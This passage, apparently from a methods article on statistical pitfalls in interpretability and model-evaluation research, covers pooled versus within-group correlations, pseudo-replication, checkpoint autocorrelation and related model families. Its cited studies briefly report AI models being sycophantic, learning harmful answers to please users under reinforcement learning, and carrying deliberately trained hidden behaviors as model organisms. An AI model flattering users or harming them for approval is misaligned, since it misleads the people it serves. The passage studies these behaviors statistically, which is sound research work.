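The 2,750 points also come in groups of ten that share a role. A correlation across all of them does not show whether, within a role, a question that pushes the model further from the assistant also makes it more harmful. Nor does it show what happens when someone moves the projection directly. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models' personas drift in long coding sessions, steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the assistant end of the axis. The projection recovered steadily but the judged behavior did not, and across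 steering strengths the two had a Spearman correlation of −0.80. The test used one layer and did not separately check whether steering had damaged the model's fluency. Its result also seems to conflict with steering experiments in *The Assistant Axis*, where moving models toward the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The two studies measured different behaviors, so both results may hold.

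### Removing differences between families of behavior

A model organism is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to show some behavior, to test whether interpretability tools detect it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied whether organisms that stayed closer to the original model in ability and style were easier or harder to examine. They used 19 small organisms from three families. One family gives false baking advice, one keeps bringing up Italian food, and one keeps bringing up submarines.

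Some of these behaviors are much easier to detect than others, which could create a correlation between families. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each family's average from both variables before correlating them. They compared four measures of an organism's quality with four scores from interpretability tools, and corrected for the 16 tests. Three correlations remained significant, all for the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Its success at revealing the behavior had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with how natural the organism's written reasoning looked. The 95% intervals were wide, from 0.39 to 0.92 for the largest correlation and from 0.09 to 0.84 for the smallest.

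Wang and colleagues then found another grouping within the families. Nine organisms were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and ten were trained to imitate example texts. The preference-trained organisms tended to score higher on knowledge, chat quality and the logit lens, and the researchers conclude that this split accounts for most of the correlation. Quality and legibility are correlated in these organisms, but the training method may be responsible for both.

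Their analysis of 80 other organisms, which follow hidden rules for recommending whether to buy a car, shows a missed grouping more clearly. After they subtracted the average for each rule depth, more capable organisms still had rules that were easier to recover. But the same correlation appeared for an agent that saw only ten of an organism's yes-or-no answers and never interacted with it, so the organism's general ability could not have affected the agent's success. Within a given depth, some rules reduced to a single condition, such as whether the car was used. Simple rules are easier to recover and do less damage to a model during training. Once they controlled for rule simplicity, none of the correlations remained significant after correction.

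### Steering effects that run backwards

The average effect of an intervention can also hide differences between examples. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum post, describes steering a model on questions about gun rights. The average effect increased smoothly with steering strength, but in a significant fraction of examples steering pushed the model the opposite way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured such reversals across 40 datasets.

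Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of two-choice questions. They built steering directions from seven types of prompt, and all seven shifted the model toward the intended answers on average. But steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

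A p-value can be very small even when there are many reversals. If the effects on individual questions follow a normal distribution, a third of them will be negative when the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With the 500 test questions that Braun and colleagues used per dataset, that average would be almost ten standard errors from zero. The forum post recommends reporting the variance beside the mean, but the share of reversed answers shows the same problem more directly.

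### Reporting the parts side by side

A paper can avoid this problem by reporting three correlations: one across all points, one across group averages, and one after subtracting each group's average from both variables. For the three invented datasets, these are 0.86, 1.00 and 0.00. The paper should also report the number of groups, because the perfect correlation here comes from only three averages.

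Which group averages to subtract depends on the decision. The hypothetical team should subtract trait averages before pooling its 240 points, because projections onto different directions may not share a scale. To choose a checkpoint within a training run, it should also subtract each run's average. To screen datasets, it should keep the differences between dataset averages, because those are what it needs to predict.

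It is normal for the within-group r to be somewhat lower than the pooled r, because the projection usually varies less within groups. In the invented example, the range-restriction formula predicts a within-group r of about 0.53, so range restriction alone does not explain the observed value of zero.

Some predictors still correlate with the outcome within groups. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tried to predict how strongly a model responds to steering, using six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor divides the squared distance between the average activations for desired and undesired answers by the scatter around those averages. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and 0.74 after they controlled for either dataset or layer. The rank correlation after controlling for dataset was lower, at 0.56, but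 still substantial. The correlation for another measure, the intrinsic dimension of the activation differences, fell to 0.07 after they controlled for layer.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports a similar check on a direction that orders social roles from small-scale to large-scale. In two models, the rank correlation between the roles' projections onto this direction and their scale was about 0.95 across all roles, 0.86 among generic roles and 0.81 among specific ones. The paper treats the check as supportive but not definitive, because the generic roles are mostly small-scale.

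Averaging within-group correlations can hide differences between the groups. In a further set of 163 organisms with demographic biases in medical reasoning, Wang and colleagues correlated chat quality with how much of the bias another interpretability tool revealed. The correlation was 0.29 for racial bias, −0.40 for gender bias and −0.49 for age bias. A weighted average of about −0.18 would hide the positive correlation for racial bias and understate the strength of the negative ones for gender and age bias.

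Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared 11 models' self-reports with their later behavior in the same conversation, calculating correlations separately for each model. The average correlation was 0.25, but individual models ranged from −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A developer using Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need that model's own correlation, because the average has the opposite sign.

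## Do checkpoints, prompts and tokens count as separate observations?

Computing a separate correlation for each group doesn't show how many independent observations the group contains. The invented team saved five checkpoints per training run. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same network, so their projections and judge scores will be similar even if projections are unrelated to behavior. Counting such related measurements as independent observations is called pseudo-replication.

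### Hurlbert's leaf bags

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes a researcher testing whether maple leaves rot faster in one meter of water than in ten. The researcher leaves eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a significant difference. The 16 bags are good evidence that the two spots differ but poor evidence that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Similarly, 10,000 answers from each of two fine-tuned models can show that the models differ, but not that the training data caused the difference, because two runs on the same data might have differed as much.

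Collecting more samples makes the mistake worse. In another of Hurlbert's examples, one half of a field has 52 beetles per square meter and the other has 50, and a researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that does nothing to beetles. With three samples from each half, a t-test shows a false effect 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 300 samples from each half, it does so 88% of the time, because the larger sample makes the small existing difference detectable. If the researcher had divided the field into many small plots and sprayed half of them at random, the rate would have stayed at 5% for any number of plots. This problem is especially likely in language model research, because another thousand answers cost far less than another training run.

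Of the 101 field experiments in Hurlbert's survey that used significance tests, 48 contained pseudo-replication. Hurlbert recommends reducing each experimental unit, such as a plot, to the mean of its samples. Extra samples still help because they make that mean more precise.

Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that the idea of pseudoreplication received very little critical analysis before it became a standard for accepting or rejecting papers. A blanket rule against related measurements would be too strict, because they usually carry some extra information, and the amount can be estimated.

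### The design effect

The share of variance that lies between groups is also called the intraclass correlation (ICC). It equals the correlation between two measurements from the same group. If n measurements come in groups of m, the variance of their mean is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. With an ICC of 0 this is n, and with an ICC of 1 it is n/m, the number of groups. Even a small ICC matters in large groups. If a study collects 200 answers to each prompt and the ICC is 0.05, the design effect is about 11.

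For a correlation, both variables matter. If x and y have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, r is the average of the products xᵢyᵢ. When x and y are unrelated, the variance of this average is 1/n² times the sum, over every pair of points i and j, of the correlation between xᵢ and xⱼ times the correlation between yᵢ and yⱼ. Each point contributes 1 when paired with itself and ICC_x × ICC_y when paired with each of the m − 1 others in its group. The design effect is therefore

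1 + (m − 1) × ICC_x × ICC_y

With 20 points per group and ICCs of 0.5 and 0.2, the variance of the correlation is inflated by a factor of 2.9, compared with 10.5 for the mean of x alone. If either variable's values are independent within groups, there is no inflation. If a study pairs one projection per checkpoint with the scores of 100 separate answers, the projection has an ICC of 1, and the formula becomes the one for the mean of the scores. These results are exact only when the true correlation is zero, but they are a reasonable guide to how far a p-value overstates the evidence.

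### The Gemini sycophancy audit

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts that invite flattery or false agreement. Each model answered each prompt under three conditions: no added instructions, a short instruction to put truth first, and a longer reasoning procedure. An LLM judge scored the answers for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Some batches ran more than once, so the dataset has 8,830 responses instead of the planned 8,400.

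The paper's main tests treat these responses as independent, but Keough reports an intraclass correlation by prompt of 0.171 in the limitations section. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15 and the effective sample size is about 1,716. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

That factor applies to averages over the whole dataset. A single generation has fewer responses per prompt, about 6.7 for Gemini 2.0, so if the ICC were the same, the interval for its average would be only about 1.4 times too narrow. Every generation answered the same prompts, so the effect of a prompt that draws flattery from all of them largely cancels out when generations are compared.

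Keough's check uses this by ranking the three generations within each prompt, which gives 350 paired comparisons. The test statistic falls only from 294 to 243, and p is still about 10⁻⁵³. The check therefore supports the main finding that, with no added instructions, Gemini 2.5 models were more sycophantic (2.64 on average) than the generations before (1.90) and after (2.01).

The evidence is weaker for a second finding, that the correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 across the generations. A test comparing the first and last values gave z = 9.12, which Keough considers overstated because the test assumes separate samples and both correlations come from the same prompts. Dividing z by 2.3 would reduce it to about 4, which is still hard to attribute to chance. This is a rough estimate, because the right divisor also depends on how strongly the untruthfulness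 scores cluster by prompt.

Even 350 may be too high a count of separate observations. Keough wrote ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had another language model, Claude 4.5 Opus, generate most of the rest from them. Prompts based on the same ten samples may resemble each other more than questions from different users would.

### Tokens and cross-validation

Pseudo-replication can also inflate the measured accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from activations. Researchers usually test probes by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, train the probe on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set once.

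One informal experiment shows how counting tokens as separate observations can go wrong. R1-Qwen-1.5B answered 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, producing more than 10,000 tokens. A logistic regression then predicted which of the 50 answers a token came from, using only that token's activations at layer 10. In five-fold cross-validation, it was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A random forest reached about 65%.

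Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations can predict wrong answers, and labels every token by whether its answer was correct. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation assigns tokens to folds at random, so nearly every answer has tokens in both the training and the test data. A probe can then identify which answer a token came from and output that answer's label, without detecting anything about correctness. If half the answers are correct, and the probe identifies the answer for 90% of test tokens and performs at chance on the rest, its accuracy will be about 95%, but it would be 50% on tokens from new answers.

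The solution is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all the tokens of an answer on the same side of the train-test split. The right group depends on the claim. If the dataset has several answers to each prompt and the probe is supposed to work on new prompts, all answers to a prompt have to stay together. A claim about new training runs requires holding out whole runs. Nghiem and colleagues met this standard by testing their monitors on 36 runs that were not used for fitting.

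Grouping corrects the test, but the probe may still learn quirks of individual answers during training. Keeping one token per answer is a simple alternative when there are enough answers. The margin of error should also reflect the number of groups. With 10,000 independent tokens, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the tokens come from 50 answers, and each answer's tokens are either all classified correctly or all classified incorrectly, the standard error is 5.7 points.

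### Checkpoints along a run

Checkpoints close together in a training run are more alike than those far apart. Researchers who treat them as separate observations can make the mistake Hurlbert calls temporal pseudoreplication, which is treating successive dates as separate replicates of an experiment.

The lag-one autocorrelation of a series is its correlation with itself one checkpoint later. Let a be this value for the projection and b the value for the behavior score. If the resemblance fades at a steady rate, two checkpoints that are k saves apart correlate at aᵏ in the projection and bᵏ in the score. The earlier sum over pairs of points then gives, for a long series,

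1 + 2[ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …] = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

and the effective sample size is n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

For 50 checkpoints with a and b both at 0.9, the effective sample size is 50 × 0.19/1.81, or about 5.2. With 50 independent points, a correlation of 0.28 is significant, but with five it has to reach 0.88. If the behavior score had an autocorrelation of only 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 42, because here too the inflation occurs only when both variables are related over time.

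Saving checkpoints more often barely increases the effective sample size. If the team saved 100 checkpoints over the same stretch of training, neighboring ones would be more alike, with autocorrelations of about 0.95 (the square root of 0.9), and the effective sample size would be about 5.3.

The formula assumes that both series fluctuate around a fixed level. Many quantities drift in one direction during training, and any two that do will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. If a steady upward trend accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two such series, r will be about 0.8.

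Drift can produce high correlations even without a steady trend. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces the problem to Yule's 1926 simulations, and Granger and Newbold returned to it in 1974. Yule found that the correlation between two independent series with some kinds of drift did not seem to settle on any value as the series grew longer. The standard example is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. For two independent random walks, r has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 however long they are. This is the case in the formula above where a and b approach 1 and the effective sample size approaches zero.

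### One correlation per run

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem carefully in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* They tried to predict the accuracy gap, which is how much better a model does on its training data than on new data. Their predictor was how much the distribution of the gradient over parameters differs across training examples. The gradient for an example indicates how each parameter would have to change to reduce the error on that example. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination, for a total of 90 runs.

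They computed one correlation per run across its checkpoints and averaged the 90 results, so a run with many checkpoints counted no more than any other. They then fitted a trend over training time to each variable, subtracted it, and correlated what was left, repeating this for three shapes of trend. They also correlated changes over one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to see whether the gap grew faster when the predictor grew faster.

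| Version of the correlation | Average over 90 runs | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.841 | 90 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 |
| One-epoch changes | 0.587 | 85 |

Time alone correlated with the accuracy gap at 0.691 on average, so the raw 0.841 is weaker evidence than it looks. The lower rows are stronger evidence. A quadratic or logarithmic trend can account for the typical quick rise and then plateau, and the correlation was still positive in at least 79 of 90 runs after the researchers removed either one.

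In another of their experiments, with 15 runs on artificial data, the same predictor had an average correlation of 0.830 with the gap in loss, a measure of error that also reflects the model's confidence. The correlation was positive in every run. After the researchers removed a linear trend, it averaged −0.145 and was positive in only six runs. The correlation with the accuracy gap still averaged 0.552 after the same adjustment.

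A simple test that does not depend on the number of checkpoints is to count the runs whose correlations have the same sign. The invented team would need a positive correlation in at least 12 of its 16 runs, because a count that high would occur less than 5% of the time if positive and negative correlations were equally likely. But if every run drifts the same way, all the correlations can be positive even if the variables are unconnected, as the 15 runs on artificial data suggest.

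Training runs tend to follow similar courses. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models on the same text, with six seeds for each of three architectures. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities the models assigned to the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. Fine-tuning runs on different datasets probably diverge more, but researchers should still check agreement between runs after removing trends.

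Removing a trend can also remove a real relationship. If a projection tracks unsafe behavior and both rise steadily during training, the trend contains most of the relationship, and subtracting it leaves mainly measurement noise. Correlating changes also adds noise, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. A correlation that remains after these checks is therefore good evidence, but one that disappears may have been either false or hard to separate from time. Comparing different runs at the same training step can help separate the two. If the runs with higher projections at step 100 also behave worse at step 100, time cannot explain the correlation between them.

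A study can keep successive checkpoints of one run from inflating its evidence by taking only one checkpoint from each run. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of four models on mixtures of harmful and benign examples, with 19 different proportions and ten runs per proportion, and took one checkpoint from each of the 760 runs. They used the change in weights from each run to score how harmful the fine-tuning had been. Within each model, across 190 runs, the Spearman correlation between this score and the actual proportion of harmful data was between 0.986 and 0.992. The result concerns what the models were trained on, so it doesn't by itself establish how they behave.

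### Trait-by-trait tables

Studies of spillover between traits, like Hunter and colleagues', produce a table with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured one. With 24 traits, the table has 24 × 23 = 552 cells outside the diagonal. When researchers correlate two such tables, for instance one from fine-tuning and one from prompting, the 552 pairs of cells are not independent observations, because cells in the same row or column share a trait.

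All the cells in a row come from training toward the same trait, often in a single run. If that run damaged the model, every trait in the row may have shifted. The cells in a column share a set of test questions and a judge's rubric, so a trait that shifts easily will have high values throughout its column. Each cell shares its row with 22 other cells and its column with another 22. If cells that share a row or column correlate at 0.3 in both tables, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 5, and the effective sample size is about 111. This calculation leaves out other links, such as the one between "sycophancy training changes honesty" and "honesty training changes sycophancy".

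The Mantel test takes these links into account. It shuffles the trait names in one table, moving each trait's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation with the other table. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often a shuffled table matches the other table as well as the original does. The comparison is fair because shuffling preserves the resemblance within rows and columns.

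A significant result can still arise just because some traits spread widely in both tables. To test whether one table predicts which particular traits affect each other, researchers should first remove differences between row averages and between column averages from both tables.

### Recounting the invented study

In the invented study, the three trait scores at each checkpoint describe the same network, so they are not three separate tests of it. The interval around r depends heavily on what the team counts as one observation.

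| What counts as one observation | n | 95% interval if r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| One trait at one checkpoint | 240 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| A checkpoint | 80 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| A training run | 16 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| A dataset | 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |

The table holds r at 0.90 to isolate the effect of n, although averaging the points would usually change r as well.

Counting only runs ignores any extra information from later checkpoints, but there may be very little of it. Suppose that, for a single trait, the ICC by run is 0.9 for projections and 0.8 for judge scores. By the formula for correlations, four checkpoints from one run count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 1.27 independent observations, and a fifth raises this only to 1.29. All 80 checkpoints then count as about 21 observations, and the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.96.

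A fair count of separate observations is 16 to 21 for a claim about new runs on the same eight datasets, but eight for a claim about new datasets, because both models trained on the same eight.

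## Do related models and repeated training runs count as separate observations?

For a claim about new base models, the hypothetical team has at most two observations, one for each model it fine-tuned, and fewer if the two models are related. If related models had an ICC of 0.8 for both projections and judge scores, the design effect for a pair would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.64, so the pair would count as 2/1.64, or about 1.2, independent models.

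### How models come to resemble each other

One model may be a fine-tuned or cut-down copy of another, or both may come from the same base model. Developers also reuse training data and recipes, so models that don't share a base model can still behave similarly. Any of these links can make an internal measurement and a behavior correlate across model families, even if neither affects the other.

Related models can be identified from their weights. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so two models trained from separate random starting weights are not expected to match unit by unit, but a model and its fine-tuned copy do. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this fact to look for related pairs among 21 open models that share the Llama 2 architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test detected all of them. A second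 test traced the layers of Llama 3.2's 1B and 3B models back to specific layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A study of model size that counts these three models as separate observations is partly comparing a model with models derived from it.

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both were trained on the same text or one was trained on the other's outputs. Their test can therefore miss relationships between models that matter for a correlation.

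Related models also make some of the same mistakes. The grammar test in *M-GATE* (2026) uses items that members of a five-model panel had answered incorrectly, which could put models related to the panel at a disadvantage. To check, the researchers rescored each family on items that qualified without its own panel member. Scores rose by 0.12 out of 1 for Meta's models and by 0.07 each for DeepSeek's and xAI's.

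### What linguists do about related languages

Biologists have the same difficulty with related species, and linguists, who call it Galton's problem, have it with related languages. Two languages may share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor or because one borrowed it from the other, so they are not independent cases.

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, works through a reported correlation between how many people speak a language and how many distinct sounds it has. Counting 1,182 languages as independent gives a correlation of 0.39. Jäger then fits a hierarchical model, which splits each measurement into parts:

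value = overall average + family effect + the language's own deviation

The family effect is the same for every language in a family. The model estimates a correlation of 0.58 between the family effects for the two measurements and −0.07 between the languages' own deviations, so within a family, languages with more speakers did not have more sounds. Jäger concludes that some third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident, produced the correlation between families.

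The correlation between putting grammatical markers at the front of words and having prepositions held up better. It was 0.79 when languages were counted as independent and 0.71 between families. Within families, the hierarchical model's 95% interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, too wide to show whether the tendency also exists there. Adding a family tree of the languages narrowed the interval to between 0.07 and 0.62, with a best estimate of 0.35.

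The tree helped because family effects treat all members of a family as equally close, as if Spanish were as close to Greek as to Portuguese. Within a model family, too, some members are more closely related than others. A tree of languages still leaves out borrowing between them, and a tree of language models would leave out distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

### Three families of four models

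Suppose that a team measures four models from each of three families and gets the following invented results.

| Family | Average projection | Average judge score | Models (projection, score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | (7, 24), (9, 16), (11, 16), (13, 24) |
| B | 14 | 10 | (11, 14), (13, 6), (15, 6), (17, 14) |
| C | 36 | 60 | (33, 64), (35, 56), (37, 56), (39, 64) |

Across the 12 models, r is 0.91 and the textbook p-value is about 0.00004. Within each family r is zero, so the whole correlation comes from differences between the three family averages. Those averages correlate at 0.94, but with only three points, two unrelated variables show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, 21% of the time.

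In the extreme case, the models in each family would be identical. If the projection and the behavior were unrelated across families, a test that treated the 12 models as separate observations would then give p < 0.05 about 61% of the time.

In a leave-one-family-out check, the team recomputes r with each family removed in turn. Here r is 0.97 without A, 0.97 without B and −0.52 without C, so the positive correlation depends on family C. The check is crude with three families, because removing one leaves two clusters, and two well-separated clusters always give a strong positive or negative correlation.

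An ordinary permutation test shuffles the scores among all 12 models thousands of times and recomputes r each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which r is at least as high as in the real data. A within-family test shuffles scores only among models in the same family. Each family keeps its average, so the shuffled data retain any correlation that comes from differences between families. In the example, all such shuffles give an r between 0.88 and 0.94, and 59% of them equal or exceed the real value of 0.91. The observed correlation is therefore no evidence of a relationship within families.

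This test needs several models per family. A family with one model contributes nothing, and three families of two models allow only eight arrangements, so p can't fall below 0.125.

Jäger's method fits a hierarchical model, which estimates the within-family and between-family correlations together and gives an interval for each. For the invented data, it would put the within-family correlation near zero and leave the between-family correlation very uncertain. Adding more models from the same three families would narrow only the within-family interval. Linguists can draw on many language families, but studies of language models often have five or fewer model families, which is too few to estimate the between-family correlation precisely.

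### Leaving families out in practice

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tested seven pairings of a native-language benchmark with a proxy for it, using 29 models from 17 families. It then refit each relationship 17 times, leaving out a different family each time, for a total of 119 refits. Four of the seven relationships kept their direction and stayed significant in every refit. Two others were positive in the full sample but sensitive to which models it included, and the last was never significant. With 17 families, this is a demanding test, and the four that passed are unlikely to depend on one developer's models.

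Removing single models is a weaker check. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three simulated settings where pleasing some users could mean giving them harmful answers. In a therapy setting, larger models learned less harmful behavior, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two settings, larger models learned more harmful behavior, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The researchers report that the negative correlation is robust to removing any one model. However, five of the 11 models belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so at least four of them remain after any single removal. The same 11 models can also support opposite conclusions about size, depending on the task.

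A predictor's correlation can stay stable when any one model family is left out and still be weak within a family. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) evaluates scores for predicting which vision and text models will align well and which models will merge well. For alignment, the pooled correlation was 0.91. Removing any one family changed it by at most 0.06, and the median correlation within the removed families was above 0.8. For merging, the correlation stayed between 0.67 and 0.71 whichever base model was left out. But among the candidates built on the omitted base model, the median correlation was only 0.28, and in one case the correlation was −0.13. A developer choosing among merges of one base model would get much less help from the score than a correlation of 0.7 suggests.

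### Four measures of shared representations

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) shows how much the choice of permutation test can matter. The researchers fine-tuned each of 21 models from five families on English examples of five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages. They then tested whether four measures of how far a model's languages share internal representations predicted its accuracy in the other languages.

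ILO measures how often a token's nearest neighbors in activation space come from other languages. ANC measures whether individual neurons respond similarly to a sentence and its translation. CKA compares the overall geometry of two languages' activations, and λ is the share of tokens that are more typical of another language than of their own, according to a statistical model.

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | After controlling for model size | p, shuffling within families |
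|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

When the researchers shuffled accuracy among all 21 models, ILO and ANC both had p < 0.001 and λ had p < 0.05. Only ILO stayed significant when they shuffled within families. Controlling for size did not reveal ANC's weakness, since its correlation stayed at 0.84. Part of the pooled correlation came from OPT, a family trained mostly on English that scores low on both axes. Without OPT, the correlation fell to 0.78 for ILO and 0.64 for ANC.

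ILO is the best supported of the four measures, but the evidence has gaps. Within most of these families, larger models both share more between languages and transfer better. Size could still explain the relationship within families, because the within-family shuffle does not control for size and the size control pools the families. Correcting for the four measures tested would also raise ILO's p-value from 0.014 to about 0.056. The result for ANC does not show that it fails within families, because one of the five families has a single model and the others are small. Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that for comparisons between families, their effective sample size is "closer to five" than to 21.

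### Training the same model again

Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce the most closely related models. Comparing them shows how much a result depends on chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, but doesn't extend a claim to new models or datasets.

A bootstrap over prompts leaves this variation out, as in Domingues and colleagues' narrow interval for Gemma-3-12B. In a simple design with k seeds, the variance of an average score is roughly

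V(prompts) + V(seeds)/k

where V(prompts) is the variance due to the choice of prompts and V(seeds) is the variance between training runs. More prompts shrink only the first term.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, combines the variance between training seeds and the variance between prompts in one interval. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful examples from four domains together and compared it with a merge of four models, each fine-tuned on one domain. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than the merge did. Because retraining could change either result, Nadaf pooled the variance between seeds across all conditions with more than one seed and assumed that conditions with a single seed vary as much. Adding this to the variance from a bootstrap over 52 groups of prompts gave an interval from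 9.3 to 16.0.

Seeds contributed little to that width, since their pooled standard deviation was about 0.2 and the interval extends more than 3 units on either side of the estimate. Each of the four merged models had only one seed, however, so the calculation relies on seed variance estimated from other models. The choice of outcome mattered far more than either source of noise. When Nadaf also subtracted the change in the log-probability of aligned answers, the difference became −9.2.

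### How many seeds are enough?

Seeds mattered much more in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026). Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect they had attributed to better data or a better recipe.

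Suppose that a study compares two training recipes, called arms, with n seeds each. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between the arms' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ with 90% power at the 5% level, Δ has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting an effect of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points takes about 40.

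Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. To detect the 6.3-point effect, the same formula gives 3 seeds per arm at the lower limit and about 400 at the upper. The calculation shows that one run per arm is too few, but a pilot this small can't establish how many are needed.

Some other outcomes varied much less. All three models reasoned in Greek, typically for 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, so researchers need to estimate seed variance separately for each behavior they score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did establish one effect on accuracy, a 6.9-point difference between types of recipe (p = 0.0008), because they measured it across 15 separately trained models.

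### An audit of sparse autoencoder benchmarks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once. Researchers hope that each direction will then correspond to a concept people can understand, and they compare designs with SAEBench, a set of benchmarks.

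In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether these benchmarks can distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and scored nine checkpoints per run, which gave 108 scores for each of 34 metrics. Chanin then split each metric's variance into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

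Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven metrics. Chanin treats that level as reliable evidence of a difference. Four are basic measures of the autoencoder itself, such as reconstruction error. Two come from sae-probes, which tests whether one or five of the autoencoder's directions are enough to classify text. The seventh, from the RAVEL benchmark, measures how cleanly the directions separate different facts about an entity.

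Chanin chose the 20% level from a simulation in which pure noise exceeded it less than once in 1,000 trials. That simulation treated all 108 scores as independent, but a seed can shift all nine checkpoints of its run. A stricter check treats the 12 runs as the independent observations. If the variants did not differ, the variance between their averages would be about a third of the variance between seeds, because each average covers three runs. For the RAVEL metric, variants account for 25% of the variance and seeds for 26%, and a ratio this high would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The evidence is stronger for the two sae-probes metrics, whose ratios would occur by chance about one time in 100 or less.

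On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds gave a different best variant. If the best of the four variants were random for each seed, this would happen on about 13 metrics (38%). On another nine metrics, all three seeds gave the same best variant, compared with about two expected by chance.

The benchmarks were more consistent with each other when the designs differed more. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 across four deliberately different autoencoders, with one seed each, and 0.08 across the four similar variants.

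## What does random error in an LLM judge do to a correlation?

An LLM judge may score the same answer 80 out of 100 on one call and 70 on the next. If such errors are random and independent of everything else in the study, they lower r on average. However, a high r from a noisy study is not necessarily an underestimate.

### Spearman's attenuation formula

Suppose each measurement is a true value plus a random error, so the projection is X = T_X + e_X and the judge score is Y = T_Y + e_Y. Projections contain error too, because a different set of neutral prompts would give a somewhat different average activation.

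If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, they cancel out of the covariance on average but still add to the variances:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T_X, T_Y)

Var(Y) = Var(T_Y) + Var(e_Y)

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from true differences, R_Y = Var(T_Y)/Var(Y). The standard deviation of the true scores is therefore √R_Y times that of the observed ones, and the same holds for X. Substituting both into the formula for r gives

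r_observed = r_true × √(R_X × R_Y)

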